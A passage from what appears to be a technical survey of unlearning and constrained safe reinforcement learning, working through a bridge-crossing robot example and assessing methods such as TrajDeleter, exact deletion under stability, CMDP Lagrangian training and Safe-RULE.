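The results in the grid world resembled those of the decremental method. In the recommendation task, accuracy for the forgotten user fell to 64.41 per cent. The effect was larger when the false state differed from the true one in more features. The standard setting changed three of the eight features that describe a grid state. The method was slightly slower, at 20.17 seconds for one grid.

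The second program earns reward for changing the agent's behaviour, whether or not the new behaviour is safer. A developer who wants safer behaviour could choose the false transition by hand. Suppose that crossing the bridge in the altered environment takes the robot back to the depot. Crossing is then worth 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29, because the robot still has to take the long road, while the detour is worth 8.1. The value of the short road also falls to 7.29, so the robot takes the long road from the depot and the detour from the bridge. Unlike the retention term, this training updates the values of earlier actions. Later training will undo the correction if the robot crosses the real bridge often enough, because the reward of 10 is still there.

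### Lowering the value of one trajectory

In an appendix, Ye and colleagues adapt both methods to an agent with a single environment. The developer names one trajectory to forget, and the decremental loss becomes the average of Q′(s, a) over the state-action pairs on that trajectory plus the average of Q′(s, a) − Q(s, a) over all other pairs. As the values along the trajectory fall, the agent picks other actions there and reaches different states.

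This version comes closest to removing a chosen action, because it lowers the values of particular state-action pairs without changing those of the alternatives in the same states. If the developer specifies the trajectory from the depot over the bridge, both the short road and the crossing lose value. Once their values are low enough, the robot takes the long road, and it would also detour if it started at the bridge.

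Real trajectories are longer. A delivery of fifty moves may contain only one dangerous move, but the loss lowers the values of all fifty. A developer who wants to correct one action would therefore have to cut the trajectory down to that action, then deal with the outdated values of the moves before it. The printed loss also probably contains an error. The stated objective keeps the size of the difference between Q′ and Q small, but the loss omits the absolute value, so lowering every value in the environment would reduce the loss further.

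Ye and colleagues tested this version only in the grid world, where the agent earned less along the forgotten trajectory and still did well on the others. Gong and colleagues have a similar aim in offline reinforcement learning.

### Overwriting stored values

The methods so far change the values through further training. *Selective Amnesia*, by Yang and colleagues and described in the previous section, edits the Q-table directly. It targets an observation, such as the flag for a collected token. The method follows trajectories from the original policy and looks for the step where the flag changes.

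At that step, it copies in the action's Q-value from the same situation with the flag still at its starting value. It then carries the correction back to earlier steps, as in the bridge example.

Yang and colleagues define *unlearning accuracy* as the share of test observations on which the edited policy and a retrained one pick the same action. In the 3×3 grid, it was 100 per cent both when they removed only the flag and when they also removed the reward of 2 for the token. In CliffWalking, where the flag recorded a visit to a waypoint, it averaged about 86 per cent across the ten policies, with a standard deviation of 4.56 points.

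Agreement with a retrained policy does not measure safety. The two CliffWalking policies disagreed on about one observation in seven. Disagreements hardly matter on open ground, where several moves are equally good, but beside the cliff one wrong move causes a fall. Yang and colleagues don't report where the disagreements occurred or how often either policy fell. They present the method as suitable for neural networks too, but all their reported experiments use tables.

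Making an agent forget an observation can remove an unsafe action that depends on it. Yang and colleagues mention driving behaviour caused by a faulty sensor. Similarly, a delivery robot that crosses the bridge only when a "late" flag is on would stop crossing if it forgot the flag. But if the robot crosses whether or not it is late, forgetting the flag would not stop it, and forgetting a reading of the bridge's condition could make it cross more often.

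The developer would have to supply the new value to apply the same steps to an action. For an observation, the table already contains one, the value of the same situation with the flag off, but it has no equivalent for an unsafe crossing. Any value below 8.1 makes the robot detour. However, as the previous section showed, a value just below 8.1 lets the habit return after a single exploratory crossing.

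### Does a worse policy make a safer agent?

Ye and colleagues' two main methods both aim to make the agent perform badly in the environment it has to forget. In their conference slides, they give safety-critical systems as one reason for unlearning, with the example of a car or robot that acts dangerously on outdated knowledge. But in their own safety test, which used an agent trained to land an aircraft by moving up, down, left or right around obstacles, the number of collisions tripled after they applied either method.

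A trained policy usually contains far more safe choices than unsafe ones, and degrading the policy affects them all. For example, if a flight path has twenty places where one of the four moves hits an obstacle, a policy that makes the wrong move at one of them has one collision per flight. An agent that chooses at random has forgotten that mistake along with the nineteen correct choices, so it makes the wrong move a quarter of the time at every place and averages five collisions.

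The outcome also depends on whether the reward already penalizes the danger. If the landing agent loses reward for each collision, training it to minimize reward will make it look for obstacles to hit. If the reward ignores collisions, minimizing it gives the agent no reason to avoid them. Ye and colleagues treat the aircraft result as a trade-off between privacy and safety and call for extreme caution where safety matters most. But when the purpose of unlearning is safety, the collisions mean the method has failed.

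A greedy agent stops taking an unsafe action once the action's Q-value falls below that of the best safe action in the same state, with enough margin to withstand errors and further training. The safe actions should keep their order. A large enough penalty on the unsafe action does both in any state that the agent keeps visiting during training, and so does the single-trajectory loss if the trajectory contains only unsafe moves. The forgetting term in the decremental loss does not, because it also erases the order of the safe actions.

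## Does deleting the data that taught a behaviour remove it?

Deleting the data that taught an agent a behaviour does not reliably remove the behaviour, because other data may teach the same behaviour or the skills behind it.

Ye and colleagues retrained an agent from scratch without one environment, and it did about as well there as before. But a baseline that reversed the sign of the learning loss on samples from that environment sharply reduced the agent's performance there.

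Both baselines took just under 200 seconds in the grid world, so extra computation doesn't explain the difference. Plain retraining discards the unwanted samples, whereas the reversed loss uses them to push the agent away from what it learned.

Removing a behaviour is a different goal from deleting the data that taught it, and the two can conflict. A developer may need that data to train the behaviour away, while a privacy request would require erasing it.

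### Deleting crossings from a log

Suppose a developer trains the bridge robot offline on a log of 100 crossings, some detours and some deliveries by the long road. Every crossing earned 10, so a learner that keeps a table and averages the recorded outcomes values crossing at 10. If the developer deletes 99 of the crossings and retrains, the average is still 10 and the robot still crosses. Some offline algorithms also keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, and a robot trained with one of these would cross less often as crossings became rarer in the log.

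If the developer deletes all 100, the table holds no value for crossing. A learner that chooses only among recorded actions then takes the detour at the bridge. Retraining also recomputes the values of earlier choices, so the value of the short road falls to 7.29 and the robot leaves the depot by the long road. Complete deletion therefore gives the best safe route, whereas forbidding the crossing alone did not.

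Deleting whole trajectories may not be enough, because bootstrapping can join pieces of different ones. Suppose the developer deletes every delivery that went from the depot over the bridge, but the log also contains a delivery that started at the bridge and crossed it. The learner gives crossing a value of 10 based on that record, and it learns from a detour delivery that the short road leads to the bridge. It therefore gives the short road a value of 9.0, and the robot follows a route that no remaining delivery took. To prevent this, the developer would have to search the log for individual crossings.

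A neural network assigns a value even to actions with no records. If the log shows robots earning high rewards for crossing sound bridges, the network may assign a similar value to crossing the weak one. Many offline algorithms reduce this risk by keeping the values of unrecorded actions low, but this works only if the network can tell the weak bridge from the sound ones.

### Forgetting trajectories without an environment

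In TrajDeleter, Gong and colleagues' method for offline agents, the developer has the dataset, the trained actor and critic, and a list of trajectories to forget, but cannot run the environment. They argue that environment poisoning does not work here because the developer would have to falsify what the agent observes after each action. Ye and colleagues suggest altering the stored samples instead, but report no experiments that test this.

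The developer could also change the recorded rewards. One version gives every step of the unwanted trajectories a random reward, drawn uniformly between the lowest and highest in the dataset, and then continues training. In the bridge example, this can make the approach to the bridge more attractive. The move from the depot to the bridge earns 0, but a random reward between 0 and 10 averages 5. If half the records of that move belong to the unwanted trajectories, its average reward becomes 2.5. Even if the robot then takes the detour, the short road is worth 2.5 + 0.9 × 8.1 = 9.79, which is more than the long road's 8.1 and more than the short road was worth before. The robot may also keep crossing the bridge. If the log contains only one crossing, its new reward has a 19 per cent chance of exceeding 8.1, in which case the robot would still prefer crossing to the detour.

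Giving every step the worst possible reward avoids these accidents, but it penalises the harmless moves as much as the dangerous one. If other trajectories pass through similar states, the agent also gets contradictory rewards for nearly identical moves. Gong and colleagues warn that this could damage performance, and they tested only the random version.

### The two phases of TrajDeleter

TrajDeleter leaves the rewards alone and changes the objective. In the *forgetting* phase, which lasts 8,000 training steps, it updates the actor to maximise

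(average of Q′(s, π′(s)) over retained states) − λ × (average of Q′(s, π′(s)) over states in the forget set)

Here π′(s) is the action that the edited policy takes in state s, Q′ is the estimated value of that action, and λ (lambda) is the weight on forgetting, set to 1 in the main experiments. The actor learns to choose good actions in the retained trajectories and poor ones in the trajectories to forget. The critic keeps learning from the whole dataset with its true rewards.

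Pushing in two directions at once can make training unstable, so a *convergence* phase of 2,000 steps follows. Using only the retained data, it pulls the new Q-values towards the original ones and continues to train the actor. Without this phase, the average return fell by about 1,300 points in one task, where a normally trained agent earned about 3,400, but rose slightly in another. The phase had almost no effect on how much the agent forgot. In tests with a fixed total of 10,000 steps, reported in Gong and colleagues' conference slides, the number of forgetting steps mattered much more than the number of convergence steps.

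The forgetting objective is a poor match for removing one unsafe action because it works on states, favouring whichever action the critic values least in each. At the bridge, that is the detour, so the robot stops crossing. But once it detours, the short road is worth 7.29 and the long road 8.1, so at the depot the forgetting term favours the short road. By itself, the term therefore leads the robot to its slowest route. The retained deliveries counteract this, and λ sets how strongly.

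If the robot could also drive off the edge of the bridge, for a reward of zero, the forgetting term would push the policy towards that rather than the detour. This kind of forgetting is poorly suited to trajectories that contain a dangerous, badly rewarded action, because it moves the policy towards low-value actions.

The critic also still assigns the crossing a value of 10. Ordinary training with that critic would push the actor back towards crossing, so, as in the bridge example, TrajDeleter suppresses the action without removing it.

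### What the TrajDeleter experiments measured

Gong and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots that learn to move forward as fast as possible: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2D and Half-Cheetah. They trained agents for each robot with six offline algorithms (BEAR, BCQ, CQL, IQL, PLAS-P and TD3PlusBC), then had the agents forget 1 or 5 per cent of the trajectories. An auditing tool, examined in a later section, estimated how many of these trajectories still influenced the agent. It compares the values the edited agent gives to states along a trajectory with the values given by agents known to have trained on that trajectory.

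The table gives the percentage of forgotten trajectories that the tool still detected, averaged over the six algorithms and both sizes of forget set.

| Task | Retraining from scratch | Further training on the retained data | Random rewards | TrajDeleter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2.7 | 73.8 | 51.6 | 7.4 |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.6 | 49.2 | 27.7 | 0.5 |
| Walker2D | 1.9 | 60.1 | 33.2 | 9.5 |

Continuing to train on the remaining data left most of the deleted data's influence in place on two of the three tasks. TrajDeleter came much closer to the result of retraining and took 3.2 to 3.4 minutes, compared with 199 to 223 for retraining. Continued training and random rewards were just as fast, so TrajDeleter's advantage over them is that it removes more of the influence. Its return stayed close to that of the retrained agents (discussed in a later section).

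TrajDeleter probably failed in four of the 36 combinations of task, algorithm and forget set, which the averages don't show. In those four, all with PLAS-P on Hopper and Walker2D, the tool detected between 40.5 and 60.7 per cent of the forgotten trajectories, compared with at most 3.5 per cent in the other 32. Gong and colleagues suggest that the tool is inaccurate for PLAS-P, because on Hopper it recognised only 54 per cent of the trajectories that the agent had trained on when 1 per cent of the data was set aside. But a tool that misses trajectories would underestimate the remaining influence, so this doesn't explain the high figures. For the same algorithm and tasks, the tool detected no more than 4.3 per cent after retraining.

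Even where the method worked, the experiment gives little evidence about removing unsafe habits. Gong and colleagues ensured that the same policy had produced both the forgotten and the retained trajectories, so both sets showed the same way of moving. The agent forgot particular examples but kept moving in much the same way, as a privacy request would require. A developer who wants to remove an unsafe way of moving would need the movement itself to change.

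Their test with poisoned data comes closer to that aim. They set the recorded actions in 1 or 5 per cent of the trajectories to 1.5 times their mean value and trained agents on the altered data. The average return fell by 37.0 per cent on Hopper, 7.0 per cent on Half-Cheetah and 18.8 per cent on Walker2D. After the agents forgot the poisoned trajectories, their average return in each task was within 2 per cent of that of agents trained on clean data.

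Deletion had a good chance of working here because nothing in the remaining data taught the fault. The developers also knew exactly which trajectories to delete, but someone who finds a strange behaviour in a deployed agent may not. They measured return, so the test does not show how often the altered actions still occurred.

### Exact deletion at a lower cost

TrajDeleter does not guarantee that a trajectory's influence is gone, whereas full retraining does. The procedure by Nguyen-Tang and Arora gives the same guarantee and usually avoids retraining. It relies on a learning algorithm whose result depends only slightly on any one user's episode.

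*Total-variation stability* measures that dependence. A learner is ρ-stable if replacing one user's episode changes the probability of any possible outcome of training by at most ρ (rho). With ρ = 0.1, a policy that appears in 50 per cent of training runs would still appear in 40 to 60 per cent after the replacement. The two sets of outcomes overlap so much that the developer can often keep the existing policy after a deletion, since training on the changed data could equally have produced it.

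The procedure has four parts:

1. During training, the learner keeps running totals of how often the agent took each action in each state, where it led and what it earned. It adds random noise to these totals and chooses its policy from the noisy versions.
2. A binary tree stores the totals. Each leaf holds one episode, and each node above holds the sum of the two nodes below it. The total for the first seven episodes, for example, combines a node covering four, a node covering two and a single leaf. For a million episodes, no running total needs more than about 20 such pieces.
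3. When a user asks for deletion, the procedure replaces that user's episode with a neutral dummy and works up from the leaf to the root. At each node, a random test decides whether the old noisy total can stand for the changed data. The more noise there is, the more likely the total is to pass.
4. If every node passes, the policy stays as it is. At the first failure, the procedure corrects the noisy total and retrains from a later episode onwards.

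The last part needs information that real logs rarely contain. Retraining produces a different policy, which would have treated later users differently, so the developer has to know how those users would have responded. Nguyen-Tang and Arora's model assumes that a user's data includes responses to every possible sequence of actions, but a real log contains only the responses to the actions the agent took.

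### The price of a cheap deletion

The first section gives the expected computation for a deletion as ρ√(ln T) of that needed for retraining, where T is the number of episodes. That figure comes from the paper's abstract and leaves out a constant. In the theorem behind it, the probability of having to retrain is ρ√(2 log₂ T), which is about 1.7 times as large. Retraining can start partway through the data, so the expected computation may be lower than that probability suggests.

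A smaller ρ makes deletion cheaper but learning slower. The cost to learning is the *regret*, the total reward that the agent forgoes compared with the best policy. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the regret is at most about

H²√(SAT) + H³S²A + H^2.5 S²A / ρ

S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode. Only the last term depends on ρ. The bridge example has seven states, two actions and episodes of up to four moves. For a problem of that size, with a million episodes and rewards scaled between 0 and 1, the trade-off is as follows.

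| | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a deletion relative to retraining, from the abstract | 37% | 3.7% |
| Probability of having to retrain, from the theorem | 63% | 6.3% |
| Last term of the regret bound | about 31,000 | about 314,000 |

The first term, which is unrelated to unlearning, is about 60,000. The second term, which stability adds, is about half the first at ρ = 0.1 and five times the first at ρ = 0.01. The two are equal at ρ ≈ 0.05, where a deletion takes about 20 per cent of the work of retraining, according to the abstract's formula.

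The regret grows because a smaller ρ needs more noise. In this example, the noise at each node of the tree has a standard deviation of about 109 visits at ρ = 0.1 and 1,090 at ρ = 0.01. The learner gives an action the highest possible value until its noisy count passes a threshold, which is roughly 24,000 visits at ρ = 0.1 for a 95 per cent guarantee. A robot trained this way might cross the weak bridge thousands of times before it gave the crossing a realistic value, so this kind of training is suited to a simulator.

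The guarantee weakens quickly as the problem grows. On a 10 × 10 grid with four moves and episodes of 20 steps, the last term of the bound is about 716 million at ρ = 0.1, but the agent can lose at most 20 million over a million episodes. The bound therefore gives no useful guarantee here, although the real loss may be far smaller. Nguyen-Tang and Arora prove that some problems have an unavoidable loss that grows as HSA/ρ, which is 80,000 on this grid.

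Storage also grows with the number of episodes. Even for the small bridge table, each episode adds about 500 numbers, or at least 500 million over a million episodes. Nguyen-Tang and Arora leave the extension from tables to neural networks as an open question.

### Why exact deletion leaves habits in place

The procedure deletes one user's episode and does not let a developer choose an action to remove. Stability also limits how much any single deletion can change what the agent does. Suppose 95 per cent of training runs on the full data produce a policy that crosses the bridge. After the exact deletion of one user's episode, at least 85 per cent of runs would still produce such a policy if ρ = 0.1, and at least 94 per cent if ρ = 0.01.

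Each further deletion can shift the probability by at most another ρ. To bring the share of crossing policies from 95 per cent down to 5, the developer would have to delete at least 9 users' episodes at ρ = 0.1 and at least 90 at ρ = 0.01. If the other users' data also supports crossing, the developer may have to delete all of it. So when a stable learner needs less computation to delete one person's data, that deletion can also do less to remove an unsafe habit.

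Deleting data can even make a policy less safe. *UBA-ORL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that, in the settings it tested, a deletion request made in bad faith can bring back unsafe behaviour, so developers should test a policy again after every deletion.

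## How is unlearning done when the agent must also respect a safety constraint?

Developers who aim for cost reduction, one of the four goals in the first section, limit expected cost and keep as much reward as they can within that limit. In the bridge example, such a limit can still allow the robot to cross in a fifth of its deliveries.

### A limit on expected cost

The standard model is the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP). After every action, the environment returns a cost c as well as a reward r. The agent looks for a policy π that solves

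maximise J_r(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

subject to J_c(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ κ

J_r is the expected return, J_c the expected discounted cost and κ the cost threshold.

Suppose crossing the weak bridge costs 1 and every other move costs 0. The robot crosses on its second move, so a delivery with a crossing has a discounted cost of 0.9. If the developer sets κ to 0.18, the robot may cross in at most 0.18 / 0.9 = 20 per cent of deliveries. The best policy under this budget takes the short road over the bridge in 20 per cent of deliveries and the long road in the rest. Its return is 0.2 × 9.0 + 0.8 × 8.1 = 8.28, compared with 8.1 for the best route that never crosses.

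The robot would also meet the budget if it always took the short road and then crossed one time in five, but it would earn only 7.63, because the detour is slower than the long road. It should therefore randomise at the depot. *Age Minimization with Energy and Distortion Constraints* (2023) similarly proves that, in a problem with a limit on energy use, an optimal policy is a mixture of two deterministic policies that differ in at most one state.

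### The multiplier as a price

Most methods replace the limit with a price on cost. They add a number λ (lambda), the *Lagrange multiplier*, which is at least zero, and work with

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − κ)

*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011) gives conditions under which the constrained problem becomes an ordinary one whose reward subtracts a multiplier, λ, times any cost. At the depot, the short road followed by a crossing is then worth 9.0 − 0.9λ, and the long road is worth 8.1. The two are equal when λ = 1, the same value at which a penalty began to work at the depot in the second section. The budget determines λ, so a developer doesn't have to choose it as they would a penalty.

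An algorithm finds the multiplier by trial. *Robust Constrained-MDPs* (2020) describes the usual procedure, which improves the policy at the current price and adjusts the price in the opposite direction. If the cost exceeds the threshold, the price goes up, and otherwise it goes down:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − κ))

Suppose η is 0.1, λ starts at 0 and the robot adopts the best deterministic policy after every change. While it crosses on every delivery, its cost is 0.9 and each round raises λ by 0.072. After 14 rounds, λ is 1.008 and the robot switches to the long road. Its cost is now 0, so each round lowers λ by 0.018, and after one round the robot crosses again. From then on it alternates between one round of crossing and four rounds of taking the long road.

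The robot's crossing rate averages 20 per cent over the rounds, exactly what the budget allows, but no single round produces a policy with that rate. If training ends in the wrong round, the developer deploys a robot that crosses on every delivery, five times as often as the budget allows. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) calls the underlying mistake the scalarization fallacy. A fixed penalty often leads to a deterministic policy, but sometimes only a randomised one solves the constrained problem.

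λ is bounded if some policy keeps its cost strictly below the threshold. The argument in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) bounds λ by the return that the safer policy gives up, divided by the gap between its cost and the threshold. The long road gives up 0.18 of return and its cost is 0.18 below the threshold, so λ is at most 1, which is its exact value here. If the threshold is zero, no policy can have a cost below it, so this bound doesn't apply.

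### A budget allows the action and a ban does not

Using a budget changes how we judge the softmax robots of the second section, which choose actions by probability. With a penalty of 1.6 and a temperature of 1, the robot takes the short road on 34 per cent of deliveries and crosses on 57 per cent of its visits to the bridge. It therefore crosses on 19.6 per cent of deliveries, at a cost of 0.177, which is within the budget. The robot with a penalty of 6.5 crosses on 1 per cent of its visits and uses about 1.5 per cent of the budget.

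The best policy also uses its budget where crossing gains the most. Suppose one delivery in ten starts at the bridge. Crossing there gains 1.9 for a cost of 1, and a crossing planned from the depot gains 0.9 for a cost of 0.9. The robot crosses on every delivery that starts at the bridge, which uses 0.1 of the budget, and on about 10 per cent of those that start at the depot. With a budget of 0.1 or less, it would cross only on deliveries that start at the bridge.

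A ban is stricter than a cost budget. The *occupancy* of a state-action pair is the expected number of times the policy uses it, discounted in the same way as reward. A budget limits the sum of all occupancies, each multiplied by its cost, whereas a ban requires the occupancy of one pair to be zero. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that a positive budget "explicitly permits a certain level of unsafety" and suits costs such as battery use better than collisions. When they raised the budget of ten existing algorithms from 0 to 15 on simulated robots, the agents became less safe, and reward rose modestly on the harder tasks and hardly at all on the easier ones.

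Other researchers apply the limit at every step. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) adds up violations without letting a safe step offset an unsafe one, because a policy with a low expected violation can still violate the constraint. The survey *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) classifies collision avoidance for cars as this kind of constraint, which depends only on the current state.

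Even zero occupancy is weaker than removal if it covers only the states that the robot reaches, as with the penalty of 1.5 in the second section. The developer can fix this by including the bridge among the starting states.

### Constrained training of an agent that already misbehaves

If a simulator is available, the developer could continue training with a cost threshold of zero. Wagner and colleagues point out that the multiplier can then only rise, because cost can't fall below zero. The agent may therefore stay unsafe for a long time if the multiplier starts low, or become permanently too cautious if it starts high.

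Another well-known method, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), makes small updates that keep the policy within the threshold. When no such update exists, it ignores reward and reduces cost as fast as it can. Wagner and colleagues give a small example in which this leaves the agent with a poor policy. The agent can reach a state that offers one safe, rewarding action and one costly action. CPO never makes the agent more likely to reach that state, because at first the agent sometimes picks the costly action there. Similarly, if the weak bridge had a very short detour, CPO could teach the robot to stay away from the bridge before the robot had learned to use the detour.

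SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction available, 75 per cent in most of the experiments. The rest of the update can improve reward. In a problem with finitely many states and actions, an idealised version provably approaches the lowest possible cost from any starting policy, and then the highest reward at that cost. The starting policy could therefore be one that already crosses the bridge.

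The practical version uses neural networks and approximate gradients, and it was tested only on agents trained from scratch. In a task where a car has to drive in a circle, 99 per cent of episodes had no violations. In a harder task, where a simple robot has to reach a goal among hazards, the figure was 68 per cent. Two competing methods reached 86 and 88 per cent on the harder task, but with negative average rewards. Setting the threshold to zero during training therefore does not guarantee that the agent will avoid every violation.

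Wu and colleagues applied constrained methods to trained agents. They fine-tuned cooperating teams with an adjustable Lagrange multiplier and with MACPO, a multi-agent version of CPO. On three of their five main benchmarks, the forbidden behaviour vanished, but the return fell to zero and the teams did not learn another way to do the task.

Their own method, CARVE, builds the alternative explicitly. Wherever the forbidden behaviour is likely, a temporary teacher weights each joint action by

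(original probability) × exp(β × task value − λ × predicted risk)

The risk is the estimated probability that the forbidden behaviour will occur, β sets the weight on task value, and λ again sets the penalty on risk. The agents then learn to imitate the teacher. The softmax bridge robot crosses 87 per cent of the time. A teacher with β = 1 would need a λ of about 8.4 to reduce crossing to 1 per cent, with the remaining probability going to the detour.

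### How Safe-RULE works

Safe-RULE, Jiang and colleagues' method, repairs offline agents trained on the falsely labelled data described in the first section. The attacker produces that data by training a policy in the same environment to maximise cost, maximise reward or minimise reward, and selecting the most extreme trajectories. The developer has the corrupted actor, a reward critic, a cost critic and the data. Jiang and colleagues assume that a detector has already separated the clean data from the poisoned data.

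Unlearning has a different objective for each network on each part of the data.

| | Clean data | Poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| Reward critic | Learns from the recorded rewards | Lowers its estimates towards a reference value |
| Cost critic | Learns from the recorded costs | Raises its estimates above κ + σ |
| Actor | Seeks reward where the predicted cost is at most κ, and lower cost elsewhere | Seeks lower reward where the predicted cost is at least κ, and a predicted cost above κ + σ |

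On the poisoned data, the critics minimise the averages of

softplus(Q_r − Q̄_r) for reward, and softplus(κ + σ − Q_c) for cost

Q_r and Q_c are the two critics' estimates for a recorded state-action pair, Q̄_r is the reference value and σ is a safety margin. The function softplus(x) = ln(1 + eˣ) is close to x when x is large and close to zero when x is very negative. The losses therefore push an estimate strongly when it is on the wrong side of its target, and the push weakens as the estimate moves past the target. Jiang and colleagues chose these losses over reversing the usual update because they expected reversal to be unstable and to leave traces of the poisoned data in the critic.

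They set κ to 10 and σ to 0.5, so the cost critic should rate poisoned actions above 10.5. The reward reference is a percentile of the values the reward critic is learning on the clean data. The main text gives the 30th percentile, but the list of settings gives the 50th, which worked best in most of their tests.

A single reference value for all states may be too high in some of them. If the clean log contains only deliveries by the long road, the three moves have values of 8.1, 9 and 10, and the median is 9. Lowering the crossing's value to 9 would still leave it above the detour's 8.1. The loss continues to lower the crossing's value past the reference, so it may eventually fall far enough, but the method never compares it with the values of the other actions at the bridge.

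### Pushing the actor towards high predicted cost

On the poisoned states, the actor minimises

[Q_r(s, π(s)) if Q_c(s, π(s)) ≥ κ, otherwise 0] + softplus(κ + σ − Q_c(s, π(s)))

The first term discourages high reward from actions that the cost critic rates as unsafe. The softplus term shrinks as the predicted cost rises, so it pushes the actor towards actions that the critic rates as unsafe. Jiang and colleagues do this deliberately, to move the policy away from what it learned on the poisoned data. But the critic has just learned to rate the poisoned actions as unsafe, so the term can also favour those.

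The balance between the terms depends on the units of cost. Suppose the reward critic values the crossing at 9, and the cost critic rates the crossing at its target and the detour at 0. With κ = 0.18 and σ = 0.5, the loss is 9.69 for crossing and 1.09 for the detour, so the robot detours. If the developer rescales cost so that κ is 10, the loss is still 9.69 for crossing but rises to 10.50 for the detour, so the same objective favours crossing. A real actor follows gradients instead of comparing two totals, but the same trade-off between the reward and cost terms applies.

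A weight β_f controls how much the poisoned data counts in the actor's loss. It starts at 0.1 and changes after every update by

0.25 × (κ + σ − average predicted cost of the actor's choices on the poisoned states)

The algorithm keeps the weight β_f between 0.01 and 1. Suppose the actor already chooses actions on the poisoned states with an average predicted cost of 4. The gap is then 6.5, and one update is enough to raise β_f to 1, because the algorithm treats safe choices in these states as incomplete forgetting.

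This is harmless if the agent never visits the poisoned states and the network can tell them apart from the states the agent does visit. Neither condition is certain in these experiments. The attacker collected its trajectories in the same environment as the clean data, so many states are probably similar, particularly at the start of an episode.

When a state appears in both datasets, the actor's two cost terms conflict. Leaving reward aside, they balance at a predicted cost of 10.25 when β_f is 1 and about 7.7 when it is 0.1, so they would push an agent with a predicted cost of zero towards the threshold. For a state like the bridge, which a robot might reach after a road closure, a safer objective would penalise high predicted cost in both datasets. Measuring the cost of episodes that start in poisoned states would show whether the difference matters, but Jiang and colleagues don't report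 this test.

### What the two lemmas guarantee

Jiang and colleagues prove one lemma for each critic. Both use the fact that softplus(x) is at least as large as both x and zero. If the reward critic's loss on the poisoned data is at most ε_r, its estimates exceed the reference by at most ε_r on average, and the share of estimates that exceed it by u or more is at most ε_r / u. If the cost critic's loss is at most ε_c, the share of poisoned state-action pairs that it still rates as safe is at most ε_c / σ.

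Without the margin σ, the bound on the cost critic would be meaningless. The margin also keeps the critic's estimates for actions similar to the poisoned one above κ, provided those estimates change slowly as the action changes.

At the margin they used, the cost lemma gives a useful bound only if the loss is very small. If every estimate equals its target of 10.5, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, and the bound is 0.69 / 0.5 = 1.39, which is uninformative because the fraction of poisoned pairs rated safe can't exceed 1. To guarantee that this fraction is at most 5 per cent, the loss has to fall to 0.025, which requires an average estimate of at least 14.2. Jiang and colleagues don't report the losses their critics reached.

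Both lemmas also concern only the critics' estimates for the recorded actions. They don't cover the actions the edited actor chooses or bound the real cost. A critic that outputs 10.5 for every poisoned pair meets its target whether the action causes a collision or does no harm. The reward-minimising attack may well add harmless but useless trajectories, and Safe-RULE teaches the critic to rate those as dangerous too.

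### What the experiments measured

Jiang and colleagues tested Safe-RULE on four tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks with safety costs. In PointGoal and PointPush, a simple robot has to reach a goal or push an object among hazards. In CarCircle, a car circles inside boundaries, and in AntVelocity, a four-legged robot moves under a speed limit. They trained agents on each task with four offline algorithms, under three attacks and at poisoning rates of 5 and 15 per cent, for a total of 96 combinations.

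Unlearning usually reduced the cost substantially. For BCQ-Lag with 15 per cent poison from the cost-maximising attack, the cost fell from 69.0 to 23.9 on PointGoal and from 136.2 to 34.4 on CarCircle. For BEAR-Lag under the same attack, it fell from 520.3 to 2.3 on AntVelocity.

A large reduction may not meet the threshold of 10, and both BCQ-Lag results miss it by a wide margin. The following counts show how many results in their main table meet the threshold.

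| Offline algorithm | Poisoned policies with a cost of 10 or less | After Safe-RULE |
|---|---|---|
| BCQ-Lag | 1 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| BEAR-Lag | 4 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| COptiDICE | 0 of 24 | 12 of 24 |
| CPQ | 14 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| All | 19 of 96 | 65 of 96 |

Poisoning had pushed 77 policies over the cost threshold, and Safe-RULE brought 46 of them back under it. Ten of the other 31 exceeded the threshold by less than 1, and the worst still had a cost of 38.3.

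The 19 policies that were under the threshold before unlearning are not evidence of safety. Six were CPQ agents on AntVelocity with a cost of zero and a return of about −3,000, so they had collapsed, and an agent that cannot do its task has few chances to break a speed limit. The attack had failed on two others, both on CarCircle, which had a cost of zero and still earned a good return. Neither group fits the threat model, which assumes that poisoning makes the policy unsafe.

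Unlearning raised the cost in 11 of the 96 combinations, sometimes from near zero to more than 8, though the cost always stayed under 10. This could be because agents that had collapsed started to move again, or because of the pull towards the threshold described above. The results can't distinguish between these explanations.

The table does not report variation between runs, which appears substantial. For BCQ-Lag on CarCircle with 5 per cent poison from the cost-maximising attack, the main table gives a cost of 10.2 after unlearning, while a later comparison of what appears to be the same setting gives 7.6, on the other side of the threshold. The paper also leaves unclear whether the reported costs are discounted. An agent that incurs a cost of 1 on every hundredth step has a total cost of 10 over a thousand steps, but a discounted cost of about 1 at γ = 0.99.

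The lemmas are about retraining the critics, which had no consistent effect on cost. Jiang and colleagues compared the full method with a version that updated only the actor, on all four tasks with all four algorithms at 5 per cent poison. Retraining the critics gave a lower cost in seven of the 16 comparisons, a higher cost in eight and the same cost in one.

They also adapted TrajDeleter, the trajectory-forgetting method from the previous section, to take cost into account. Counted the same way, the adapted version met the threshold in 69 of the 96 combinations, slightly more than Safe-RULE. But many of its agents earned almost no return, so the argument for Safe-RULE depends on the return it preserves, which a later section examines.

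### Where the unsafe labels come from

All of these methods require information about which actions are unsafe. The designer often writes a cost function, such as 1 for every collision, and sensors supply the data. If a sensor misses half of the bridge crossings, the recorded cost of a delivery with a crossing averages 0.45 instead of 0.9. The robot can then cross in 40 per cent of deliveries and appear to meet its budget of 0.18, although its true average cost is 0.36.

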